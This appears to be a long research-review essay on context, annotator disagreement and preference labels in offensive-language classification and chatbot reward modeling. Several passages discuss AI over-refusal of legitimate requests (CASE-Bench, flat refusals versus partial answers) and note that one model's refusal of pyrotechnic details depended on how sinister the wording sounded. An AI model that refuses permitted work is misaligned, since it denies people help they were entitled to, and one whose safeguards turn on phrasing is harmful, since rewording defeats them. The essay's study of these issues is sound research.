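Profile biographies contain whatever users chose to write, whereas *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the context directly, in a few words each for the situation, the speaker and the listener. For example, "Your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, it may imply that non-white people are not native speakers.

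Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 invent plausible contexts for about 11,600 potentially offensive statements and then explain the speaker's intent, the power relations, the implied stereotype and the listener's likely reaction. The result is close to a thick description of an imaginary event. People checked some of the explanations, and at least two of three annotators judged 97 percent of those likely.

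The researchers trained their own models on this material and tested them on 172 ambiguous statements. Each statement appeared once in a context that made it offensive and once in a harmless one. They kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, statement only | 50.0% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, with context | 55.2% | 89% |
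| Smaller model, with context | 66.5% | 66% |
| Larger model, with context | 71.4% | 54% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The first row is 50 percent by design, because a model that sees only the statement has to give the same answer both times and is therefore right exactly once per statement. Context decides every case in this test, unlike in a random sample. The results therefore show that a model can learn to use a description of the speaker and situation, but they don't show how often it would need to. The models were also far from reliable, since even the best one flagged more than half of the harmless cases.

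Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to chatbot requests. In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues argue that existing safety tests judge harmful-looking requests without context and so may encourage models to refuse people who have a good reason to ask. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark pairs each of 450 requests with a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 crowd workers judged each of the 900 combinations. Where the majority verdict differs between the two contexts, a model that considers only the request will get one of them wrong.

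Two other benchmarks vary what a model knows about the conversation or the user. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, uses images and dialogues in which bad intentions emerge gradually, or the same scene can serve a harmless or an exploitative goal. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* has 14,000 scenarios, with and without details about the user, because an answer that is safe for most people may be dangerous for somebody in a crisis. These benchmarks can measure whether a model handles context well, which random samples of comments can barely do. But their makers choose the contexts, and a model that does well with a tidy description of a situation may still struggle to infer the situation from a messy thread.

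### Written policies

Developers can also write a policy in ordinary language and include it in the model's instructions each time it judges a text, an approach known as policy-as-prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. A children's game could ban all swearing while a forum for adults bans only personal insults, and both could use the same model without collecting new labels or retraining it.

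Giving a classifier a written policy when it is used addresses a weakness of thin labels, which fix one standard during annotation. But a policy defines what counts as a violation and doesn't describe what happened in a particular conversation. For example, a rule that permits friends to insult each other in fun is of little use to a model that can't tell whether two people are friends.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combine instructions with information about words. They built vocabularies of derogatory English, French and Greek terms from Wiktionary, describing when each term is offensive and when it isn't. One Greek word, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men. When the system finds a listed term, a language model reads its description and decides how the text uses it. The prompts also include instructions for handling reclaimed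 words and for treating quotations as harmless. Separately, a model looks for attacks on groups without using the vocabularies.

Evaluators found that the system did better than the language model without the vocabulary. However, it labels a text free of hate speech only if the model and the vocabulary both classify it that way, so the added context can catch a slur that the model missed but can't clear a quotation or a joke that the model wrongly flagged.

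Liartis and colleagues argue that information about who wrote a post is often unavailable, and that tone, target and phrasing are often enough to recognise a reclaimed slur. That may be true of many posts, but not of those that Chance and colleagues' annotators judged differently when they imagined a different author. A more detailed policy can also change how much a model flags without making it better at telling cases apart. Given such a policy, ShieldGemma became more lenient toward both reclaimed and derogatory posts.

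### Privacy, false claims and price

Some teams try to infer the missing facts about a speaker. For *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), Tedeschini and Fasulo used a language model to guess from each post and biography whether the author belonged to or sided with the LGBTQ+ community. It labeled about 40 percent of the authors this way in both languages, although only 19 percent of the Italian posts and 15 percent of the Spanish ones contained reclaimed language. The researchers used these guesses to train part of their classifier, which scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish on their own development data. A simpler classifier using the same posts and biographies scored 0.90 and 0.67. Chance could explain both differences, so the guesses brought no measurable benefit.

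Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the danger of stereotyping. They used the guesses only in training and published no results about individuals. But nobody asked the writers, so the guesses can't be checked, and a platform that adopted the method would be sorting its users by probable sexuality. Guessing race is no more dependable, since even the dialect detector used in the studies of African American English matched Twitter users' self-reported race only loosely. Zhou and colleagues refuse on ethical grounds to infer the demographics of real writers, and they can do this because the speakers in their contexts are fictional. People can also lie about their profession, identity or relationship with the person they are talking to, and a model or moderator usually has no way to check.

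Context also makes labeling more work. In the data that Xenos and colleagues collected, the average comment had 56.5 words and the comment before it 68.8, so an annotator who reads both reads more than twice as much. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) considered it impractical to ask people to read dozens of Reddit comments before judging one, so they cut each discussion into chains of replies, ideally five comments long. Native speakers annotated just under 3,000 comments this way, and GPT-4o labeled the other 125,000 for training.

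Machine labels are much cheaper. Zhou and colleagues paid about one cent per GPT-3.5 explanation, so their whole collection of roughly 32,600 would have cost about $330 at that rate. But classifiers trained on a model's labels may learn its misreadings, such as Haiku's reaction to "you".

Teams could save money by paying for context only where it is likely to matter. The model that Xenos and colleagues trained found more than twice as many context-dependent comments as random selection did, using only the text of each comment. A moderation team could use such a model to decide when to open the thread. It would work best for comments that look incomplete, such as a bare "NO!!", and worst for those that seem clear on their own. On a Wikipedia talk page, someone replied "Great argument!" to a user who had just called another editor "inherently stupid", and the reply alone gives a moderator no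 reason to look further.

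## What annotator disagreement signals

Annotators often disagree even when they have read the same thread and know the same things about the speaker. Two of five annotators may vote "no" on whether a comment is harmful because they clicked the wrong button, or because they sincerely find it harmless and would say so again next year. The dataset records three "yes" votes out of five in both cases. Agreement scores in published hate speech research run from 0.19 to 0.98, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), and complex labelling schemes typically score lower than yes-or-no questions. A project can't tell from a low score why its annotators disagreed.

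### Five causes and their tests

| Cause of the split | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Ask the same people again later | They change their answers at random |
| Vague guidelines | Rewrite the guidelines and collect new labels | Agreement rises |
| Ambiguous text | Ask annotators what they think the text means | They give different readings, and agree once told which one to judge |
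| Missing context | Show them the thread or describe the speaker | Their answers converge |
| Different norms | Compare groups of annotators | Agreement between the groups is lower than between groups formed at random |

Asking annotators the same question again takes little effort, but *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2025) found that researchers rarely report doing it. The study's annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks.

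In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) used 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether its comments were sexist. When 96 earlier comments reappeared in later batches, annotators repeated their first answer 93.4 percent of the time. Yet across all the comments, the three annotators disagreed 34.1 percent of the time.

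These figures give a rough idea of how much disagreement carelessness can explain. Someone who slips at random on 3.4 percent of yes-or-no questions will give the same answer twice about 93.4 percent of the time. Three such people would split over about 10 percent of the comments on which they really agree, so slips could account for less than a third of the splits in the Arabic data. If annotators were as inconsistent as Abercrombie's, slips alone could split three of them over more than a third of the comments.

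Someone can also misread a comment the same way twice, so asking again would not reveal the error. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained their answers, and then checked their own and each other's explanations. Many answers that had looked like legitimate differences of interpretation turned out to be mistakes.

Wulczyn and colleagues checked for vague guidelines by trying several wordings of their question about personal attacks and keeping the one that produced the most agreement. But annotators can still disagree when the instructions are clear. Earlier research cited in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found low agreement on German hate speech even under detailed guidelines. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave their annotators illustrated guidelines covering eight types of sexism. Every annotator got at least 95 percent of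 the hidden, clear-cut test questions right, but they still disagreed on a third of the comments. A stricter guideline can also raise agreement just by making annotators apply its writer's opinion instead of their own.

Disagreement caused by ambiguity is easy to confuse with disagreement caused by different norms. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) lists sarcasm and unclear pronouns as examples of linguistic ambiguity, and separately mentions phrases that some groups accept and others find offensive. If annotators disagree about whom "they" refers to, telling them who is meant should end the disagreement. But two groups can understand a phrase the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive.

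To test whether annotators disagree because they lack context, a project has to compare their votes, as well as the majority labels, with and without the surrounding thread. Seeing the thread can change a 3–2 vote for "toxic" into a 3–2 vote against it, which reverses the majority label but leaves the annotators equally divided.

Any annotators who disagree can be sorted into opposing groups afterwards, so comparing groups requires a benchmark. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared annotators from different countries with groups formed at random. On average, agreement between two countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower than between random groups. The British agreed with the Americans and the Australians more than random groups agreed with each other, so nationality mattered much more for some pairs of countries than for others.

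### Two comments with the same vote

Suppose five annotators decide whether each of two comments is sexist, and each comment gets three yes votes. The first comment is "Women are too stupid to vote." Everybody who reads it properly calls it sexist, but each annotator makes a mistake one time in ten. The second is "Sisters should cover their hair in public." Annotators make no mistakes on this one, but half the population always calls it sexist and the other half always reads it as religious advice.

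| | "Too stupid to vote" | "Cover their hair" |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "sexist" | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Why two people said no | They slipped | They read it as religious advice |
| The same five people vote again | At least four say "sexist" 92% of the time | The same three say "sexist" |
| Majority label from five new people | "Sexist" 99% of the time | "Sexist" 50% of the time |
| Majority label from 51 new people | "Sexist" practically always | "Sexist" 50% of the time |

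Majority vote works very well for the first comment. About 7 in 100 comments like it will split the annotators three to two, but the majority will be wrong on fewer than 1 in 100, and adding annotators reduces that risk further.

For the second comment, the label depends on who was on the panel. Adding annotators does not help, because a panel of 51 is as likely to have a majority from one group as from the other. A classifier trained on that label learns the make-up of the panel as if it were a property of the comment.

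### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Real annotators differ in ways that persist. Sap and colleagues found that white and Black Americans rated posts in African American English about equally, but the same 641 people differed more in how they rated five anti-Black posts, such as "Where is white history month?" Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire scale of racist beliefs found these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53), and conservatives found them less racist (−0.44).

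Race made a much smaller difference. Black participants gave these posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. The correlation with racist beliefs is probably strong partly because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and some of the posts express the same views. In effect, people who agreed with the posts did not think they were racist. This is still a problem for a dataset, because annotators who share a prejudice are less likely to recognise it.

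Beliefs also affect judgements about sexism. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) had 109 crowd workers label tweets sent to women in public life. Workers' politics and sexist attitudes affected how many tweets they called hate speech and how often they matched the researchers' expert labels. The researchers call matching the expert labels "accuracy", though they acknowledge that these labels are not the same as the truth.

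To study how disagreement relates to raters' identities, researchers need many ratings of each text. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains chatbot conversations rated for safety by a large and varied group, along with the raters' ages, genders and ethnicities. Some conversations have 123 ratings. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) tested whether disagreements follow group lines in four datasets, two of which were the racial bias ratings from the two parts of DICES.

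Their measure of a split is based on how sharply the ratings rise to a second peak. Suppose ten people rate a comment's toxicity from 1 to 5, and four say 1, one says 2, one says 4 and four say 5. The ratings peak at 1 and 5. The share of people who say 5 (0.4) is 0.3 higher than the share who say 4 (0.1), and dividing that rise by the height of the main peak (0.4) gives a score of 0.75. Ratings with a single peak score 0. If all the low ratings came from men and all the high ones from women, each gender's ratings would score 0 on their own, so gender would account for the whole split.

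Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compared each group's score with the scores of random groups of the same size. They found significant effects of gender in three of the four datasets, and of ethnicity also in three. Most of the effects in DICES were small. The direction of the effects is unclear. They interpret a positive result to mean that a group disagrees with everyone else, but their formula gives a positive result when a group is more divided internally than random groups are.

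They also found that pooling comments can hide a split. If men object to one comment and women to another, both genders give a mix of high and low ratings overall. With only five or six annotators, some comments stayed divided no matter how the researchers grouped the people. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that about 20 annotators per comment are enough to attribute a split reliably. That is twice as many as Wulczyn and colleagues used for Wikipedia and several times as many as most datasets have.

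### Predicting a person's vote from their group

A difference between groups does not let us infer a person's opinion from their age or gender. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, in which 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments. They predicted each rating from the annotator's traits, the comment's wording and combinations of the two. Their model gave each annotator and each comment a separate baseline, so that one unusually strict woman, for example, would not make women in general look strict. It also pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero.

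No annotator trait remained a predictor on its own, including gender, age, ethnicity, politics and education. Five features of the wording did, such as the number of negative words, and so did two combinations of an annotator trait with a feature of the comment. Hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women differed in how they rated comments that named particular people.

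The original analysis of POPQUORN found effects of annotators' traits. Maurer and colleagues think the separate baselines may explain the difference in results. Because their method is deliberately conservative, it does not rule out such effects, but it does show that they are hard to separate from individual differences.

Results for other datasets varied. In one large collection with annotators from many countries, people who cared more about protecting the vulnerable rated comments differently. This effect appeared in both groups when the researchers split the annotators in two at random, but only about half of all the effects did. In another collection, the most consistent effect came from the annotator's view on whether the particular comment should be removed, which is almost the same question as whether it is toxic.

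Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why studies of demographics reach such different conclusions. They divide each person's judgement into three parts:

judgement = baseline for the text + shift for the person's group + personal remainder.

Individual differences between annotators are much larger than differences between groups. No single trait explained more than 1.7 percent of the variation in how people judged the same text in DICES, 2.6 percent in POPQUORN or 6.2 percent in the multi-country collection. Pairs of people agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time overall, and pairs from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

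Wang and colleagues then asked language models to predict the judgements, with and without a description of the annotator. The description barely helped with individual votes, raising the best F1 from 0.410 to 0.426. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for all the annotators of a text, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128.

Averaging helps because personal remainders cancel out while group shifts stay. If the remainder has a variance of σ², its average over *n* people has a variance of σ²/*n*. Suppose σ² is 0.25 and knowing the annotators' backgrounds cuts the model's own error from 0.03 to 0.01. For one person's vote, the total error falls from 0.28 to 0.26, which is hard to notice. For a panel of 25, the remainder contributes 0.01, so the total error falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

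Part of the improvement may have little to do with particular groups. Without descriptions, the models predicted that 37.1 percent of the texts would draw objections from fewer than one person in ten, but the true share was 16.8 percent. With the most detailed use of the descriptions, the predicted share fell to 25.6 percent. Describing an annotator may simply lead a model to predict more disagreement. Shuffling the descriptions between annotators would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

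A company that asked a language model to vote "as a Black woman" would therefore learn little about how any particular Black woman would vote, but it might get a somewhat better estimate of how a large, mixed group would split its votes.

### Methods that keep the votes

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose each answer, called a soft label, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for personal attacks. Both comments in the example would then have a target of 0.6 instead of 1. One soft label is not enough to tell why people split, but slips average out over many similar comments, so a model trained on them would learn a value near 0.9 for comments like "too stupid to vote" and near 0.5 for comments like "cover their hair".

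A soft label still omits who disagreed. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed a classifier with one output per annotator. All the outputs share one language model, but each learns only from its own annotator's labels. For the hair comment, the classifier could learn that Ann and Ben regularly object to such advice and that Carla never does. This works only if each annotator has labeled enough texts to learn from.

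Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in the same year, also models every annotator, but lets the system's user choose the jury that decides. A forum for Muslim women could pick jurors mostly from its own members, and the hair comment would probably stay up. A forum for women who have left strict religious families could choose differently. The method makes the choice of jury explicit, though it does not determine which jury is right. With a majority vote, the choice depends on who accepted the annotation job.

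*NUTMEG* (2025) is a statistical model for separating bad votes from sincere ones. It estimates both how reliable each annotator is and whether groups consistently answer differently, so it can discount someone who clicks at random without discarding a group that disagrees with the majority.

Learning with Disagreements, a series of competitions, scores predictions of disagreement by comparing the predicted votes with the real ones. One measure, the Manhattan distance, is twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" votes on a yes-or-no question. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist and a model predicts that all of them will, the distance is 2 × (1 − 2/3), or about 0.67. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one. The competitions also count how often a system gets an individual annotator's label wrong.

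The choice of measure can change a ranking substantially. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which six people had labeled each tweet. The team that came first when the judges scored entries against majority labels came 14th to 16th when they scored them against the full distribution of votes.

### How the methods do on contested posts

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three classifiers on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the posts. One classifier was trained on the majority vote, and the other two used methods that keep the disagreement, one with soft labels and one with separate outputs.

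| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate-or-offensive splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Neither of the two alternatives improved on majority vote, which is the ordinary method. Muhumuza and colleagues describe all three as downstream fixes that failed. The classifier with one output per annotator was at least less confident when it was wrong.

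Accuracy here means matching the majority, though, which is an odd test for methods meant to preserve the minority's view. When annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator from that panel matches the majority only 67 percent of the time. If the majority depended on who was on the panel, as with the hair comment, no classifier could reliably predict it from the text. The third classifier also averaged its outputs for 106 annotators, which turned them back into something like a single vote. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing jury learning next, but HateXplain does not record the annotators' backgrounds, which they would need to choose a jury.

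They argue that much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of where offensiveness ends and hate begins. Of the 950 contested posts in their test, 42.6 percent divided annotators only between those two labels. With three labels, an even spread across the three possible pairs would put about a third of the splits there, so the concentration is moderate. In the remaining contested posts, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong.

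The words that annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels are better evidence that they have different thresholds. For each pair of annotators who disagreed over hate or offensiveness, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The result was above a half for 58.2 percent of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators were apparently looking at the same evidence and judging it differently. But highlighting an obvious slur takes little care, so they may still have chosen their labels carelessly.

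Bazaid and Zubiaga got a similar result with the Arabic comments. Training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The models became less extreme in general without learning which comments divide people. The best model scored 0.67 at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a simple method based on word counts scored about 0.6. These models would often send the wrong comments to human moderators, though sending contested ones is a sensible idea.

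### Noise, missing context or lasting difference

One position is that disagreement is noise, which can be removed by collecting more votes and keeping the majority. That is right for comments like "too stupid to vote", and much of what annotators label is equally clear. But the Arabic annotators were so consistent that random slips would explain only a minority of their disagreements, which is strong evidence against treating all disagreement as noise.

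Others see disagreement as a sign of missing context. Seeing the thread changed many labels in the experiments with Twitter and news comments, and nobody can judge "Great argument!" without knowing what it answers. But more context does not always produce agreement. Annotators from targeted groups barely agreed with each other about reclaimed slurs, although the researchers told them to assume that the author belonged to their group.

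If careful, informed annotators still disagree, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Muhumuza and colleagues cite an argument by Eve Fleisig and colleagues that the majority may be systematically wrong when few annotators belong to the group a text attacks. For example, in a pool where 13 percent of annotators are Black, as in Sap and colleagues' study, a random panel of five has a Black majority less than 2 percent of the time. Recruiting by race would only partly solve this, because annotators' beliefs influenced their ratings of the anti-Black posts in that study far more than their race did.

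Geertz's view of interpretation is compatible with parts of all three positions. He thought that cultural analysis is never complete and anthropology progresses less by reaching consensus than by refining its debates. But he rejected the conclusion that every reading is equally good, quoting the economist Robert Solow's remark that this would be like performing surgery in a sewer because perfect sterility is impossible. Someone who takes a twitch for a wink has made a mistake, and more information can correct it.

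For annotation, this view predicts that context will eliminate some disagreements and sharpen others. Annotators who learn that the hair comment came from an imam answering a question will stop arguing about whether it was a joke. They may then disagree about something more specific, such as whether religious advice that applies only to women is sexist. If missing context explained all the disagreement, annotators would agree once they saw the context. If the disagreement were all noise, the same people would not give the same answers again. To compare these predictions, a study would have to collect annotators' reasons before and after showing them the context. HateXplain fits Geertz's prediction in one respect, because annotators who highlighted the same words still chose different labels, but they never received more context.

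The Arabic comments show why it is hard to decide whose judgement counts. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI language model, flagged 89 comments as sexist that both the annotators' majority and the classifiers trained on their labels had labelled not sexist. Thirty-five of these prescribed religious or modest behaviour for women, and all three annotators had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. The model had received the same definition of sexism as the annotators, which includes reinforcing stereotypes about women. One could argue that the model applied the definition more faithfully than people who had grown up with such advice, or that it misread ordinary piety as contempt. Each panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the local view also came from a narrow group.

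Muhumuza and colleagues want people from the targeted communities to judge posts about those communities, but they warn that the work exposes annotators to repeated slurs and threats. They ask for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental health support as a minimum, and for care about who gets to speak for a community. They also suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. They predict that this would reduce disagreement at the boundary between the two labels, which a new round of annotation could test.

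## Preference labels and reward models

Developers commonly train chatbots on preference labels. An annotator reads a request and two answers and picks the better one, and the dataset records "A" or "B". The label doesn't specify what annotators should judge, which even a harm scale from 1 to 5 does.

"Toxic" is vague, but it gives some idea of what is wrong with a text. "A is better than B" doesn't specify a criterion, such as accuracy, kindness or safety, or the reader or purpose the answer should suit. Some projects ask which answer is more helpful, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot on people's choices.) Each annotator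 may answer consistently, so asking them again would not reveal that they interpret the question differently.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a slur for gay men means. Answer A explains the word and why it hurts people. Answer B declines to discuss it. One annotator imagines a mother who found the word in her son's messages, and chooses A. Another imagines a boy looking for something to shout at a classmate, and chooses B. The dataset records one vote for each answer but not the situations the annotators imagined.

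### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The standard formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into the probability that somebody prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The probability that A is chosen over B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.88 if A scores 2 points more, and 0.12 if A scores 2 points less. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

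If P is the model's probability that a person prefers A, one vote for each answer has a combined probability of P × (1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.5. The model therefore gives A and B equal scores, as it would for two answers that differ only by a comma. But if A is 2 points better for the mother and 2 points worse for the boy, someone who knew which of them was asking could predict the preferred answer 88 percent of the time.

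Suppose a third annotator sides with Ann. If the developers train on all three votes, the best value for P is two thirds, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.69 points. If they keep only the majority vote, the pair counts as a win for A, and training pushes P toward 1, as it would if all three had agreed.

### Why annotators choose different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of such choices. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators favoured different answers in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these split pairs and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than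 one per pair.

| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a type of database. One answer described what such a server does, and the other began acting like one. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In 4 percent of the disagreements between annotators in HelpSteer2, one answer complied and the other refused. None of the disagreements came from two different ways of refusing, probably because the dataset's makers excluded unsafe content.

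Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the splits come from personal preference and not from annotators' mistakes. The table supports this only in part, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and did not ask the annotators to choose again. An annotator might choose differently another time. In two other datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who had answered most inconsistently, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The reversals show how much a harm label can depend on which annotators a project keeps, but not which verdicts were right, because the removals also changed the makeup of the panel.

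Standard reward models do not distinguish pairs of responses that split annotators from pairs that annotators largely agree on. If they did, they would score the two responses closer together when annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the scores could identify the split pairs. Standard models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. Training on every annotator's vote should shrink the gap for split pairs, but it did not improve the result.

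They then trained a model that predicts two numbers for each answer, the average score people would give it and how much their scores would vary. It reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, a modest improvement, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard models did. Developers could learn from such a model that people disagree about explaining the slur, but not that the disagreement is about who is asking.

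Many developers delete pairs of responses on which annotators disagree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), the researchers kept the three most similar votes on each pair, then dropped pairs whose votes were still far apart or averaged out to a tie. Their agreement score rose from 0.49 to 0.88, mostly because they had removed the disagreement. Developers have a practical reason to delete these pairs, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tend to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. It also reports that writing down beforehand which quality a pair is meant to compare helps to avoid this.

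### Stating the reader and the purpose

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) makes the probability of preferring one answer over another depend on the user's intention as well as on the two answers. The formula stays the same, but each answer gets a separate score for each possible intention. The request gives only part of the intention, and annotators have to guess the rest.

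Pitis and colleagues proved that a reward model's error is at most its error given the true context plus the change in its prediction when it uses the wrong one. Suppose A is 2 points better than B for the mother. The model predicts a difference of 1.5 given the mother as the user, but −1 given the boy. If it uses the boy's context when the mother is asking, its total error is 3 points, of which 2.5 comes from using the wrong context. Better data about mothers could remove only the other 0.5, which comes from underestimating A's advantage for her.

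To test whether models use context, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses which of two responses is better. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay with nutritional facts is better for a nutrition class, and one about the restaurant trade is better for a business competition. Some examples state the criterion directly, and others describe a situation from which the model must infer it.

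| Correct choices | No context | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Small reward model | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Same model, trained on such examples | 51% | 99% | 96% |

Without context, the models could do no better than chance. The trained model did well partly because the same process produced its training and test examples. On a separately made dataset, training raised its accuracy when given context from 68 to 79 percent.

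Some models also ignored context that should have changed their choice. When the instructions were to rate poor answers higher because the task called for bad examples, the small reward model still chose the answer people had liked in 65 percent of comparisons drawn from real user votes. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 39 percent.

Newer reward models still have trouble picking out the relevant part of a long context. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them with user profiles built from the World Values Survey. Each profile had about 200 statements about a person's values and four about their preferred style, and the models had to choose the answer that suited it. The best model chose correctly 42 percent of the time without a profile and about 75 percent with a full one. Given only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99 percent, though the researchers had kept only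 conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under that condition. When a user's values and style pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow style.

Reward models make errors even when given only one explicit preference. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs differently written answers with requests that call for them. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the legal meaning, and a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Three reward models averaged 65 to 70 percent accuracy. These tests use invented users and mostly machine-written answers, so they measure whether a model can follow a stated context, not whether real people in that context would agree with its choice.

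### Refusals and partial answers

In general preference data, the two answers being compared rarely differ in harmfulness. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that harm was relevant to about 6 percent of comparisons in MultiPref and in votes from a public chatbot arena, where people compare answers to their own requests. The arena's voters did not noticeably favour the less harmful answer. A reward model trained only on such votes would learn little about when to refuse.

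Developers often use a language model as a judge in place of annotators, and the judge can favor one side on questions where people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that when people disagreed about a pair in which one answer complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. It also preferred refusals that suggested professional help to ones that just said they could not comply. The judge would therefore give lower scores to a model designed to refuse whenever some users thought an answer unsafe.

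*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people rate eight chatbot answers each. The researchers gave participants a harmless or a malicious reason for each request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants liked full answers best whatever their assigned motive. The best alternative was partial compliance, which gives general information without usable detail and without announcing a refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models the researchers tested undervalued it.

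In the study, motive hardly affected how satisfied users were. This is not evidence that motive is irrelevant to harm, since someone who wants jokes to hurt a person with will be pleased to get them.

OpenAI changed the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how well an answer complies with the safety policy, and another measures how helpful it is. The reward is their product. With invented numbers, it works like this:

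| Answer to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| General guidance and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If the scores were added, full instructions would get 1.0, nearly as much as the flat refusal's 1.2. Multiplying the scores gives an unsafe answer a result near zero, however helpful it is.

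OpenAI compared two versions of its own model that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new reward was safer on requests that could be innocent or dangerous and about as safe on openly malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful.

This method partly avoids the need to know who is asking. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge when the question was worded neutrally, but refused when the same request sounded more sinister. Judging the answer's content works well there because the instructions are about equally dangerous in either case. It works less well for the jokes or the slur, where the same answer can be used to inform or to insult.

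Partial answers are also harder to check. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two AI judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless requests (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on how often models complied with harmful ones (0.36). They mostly disagreed about answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. If training makes such answers more common, it will be harder to measure how much harm remains.

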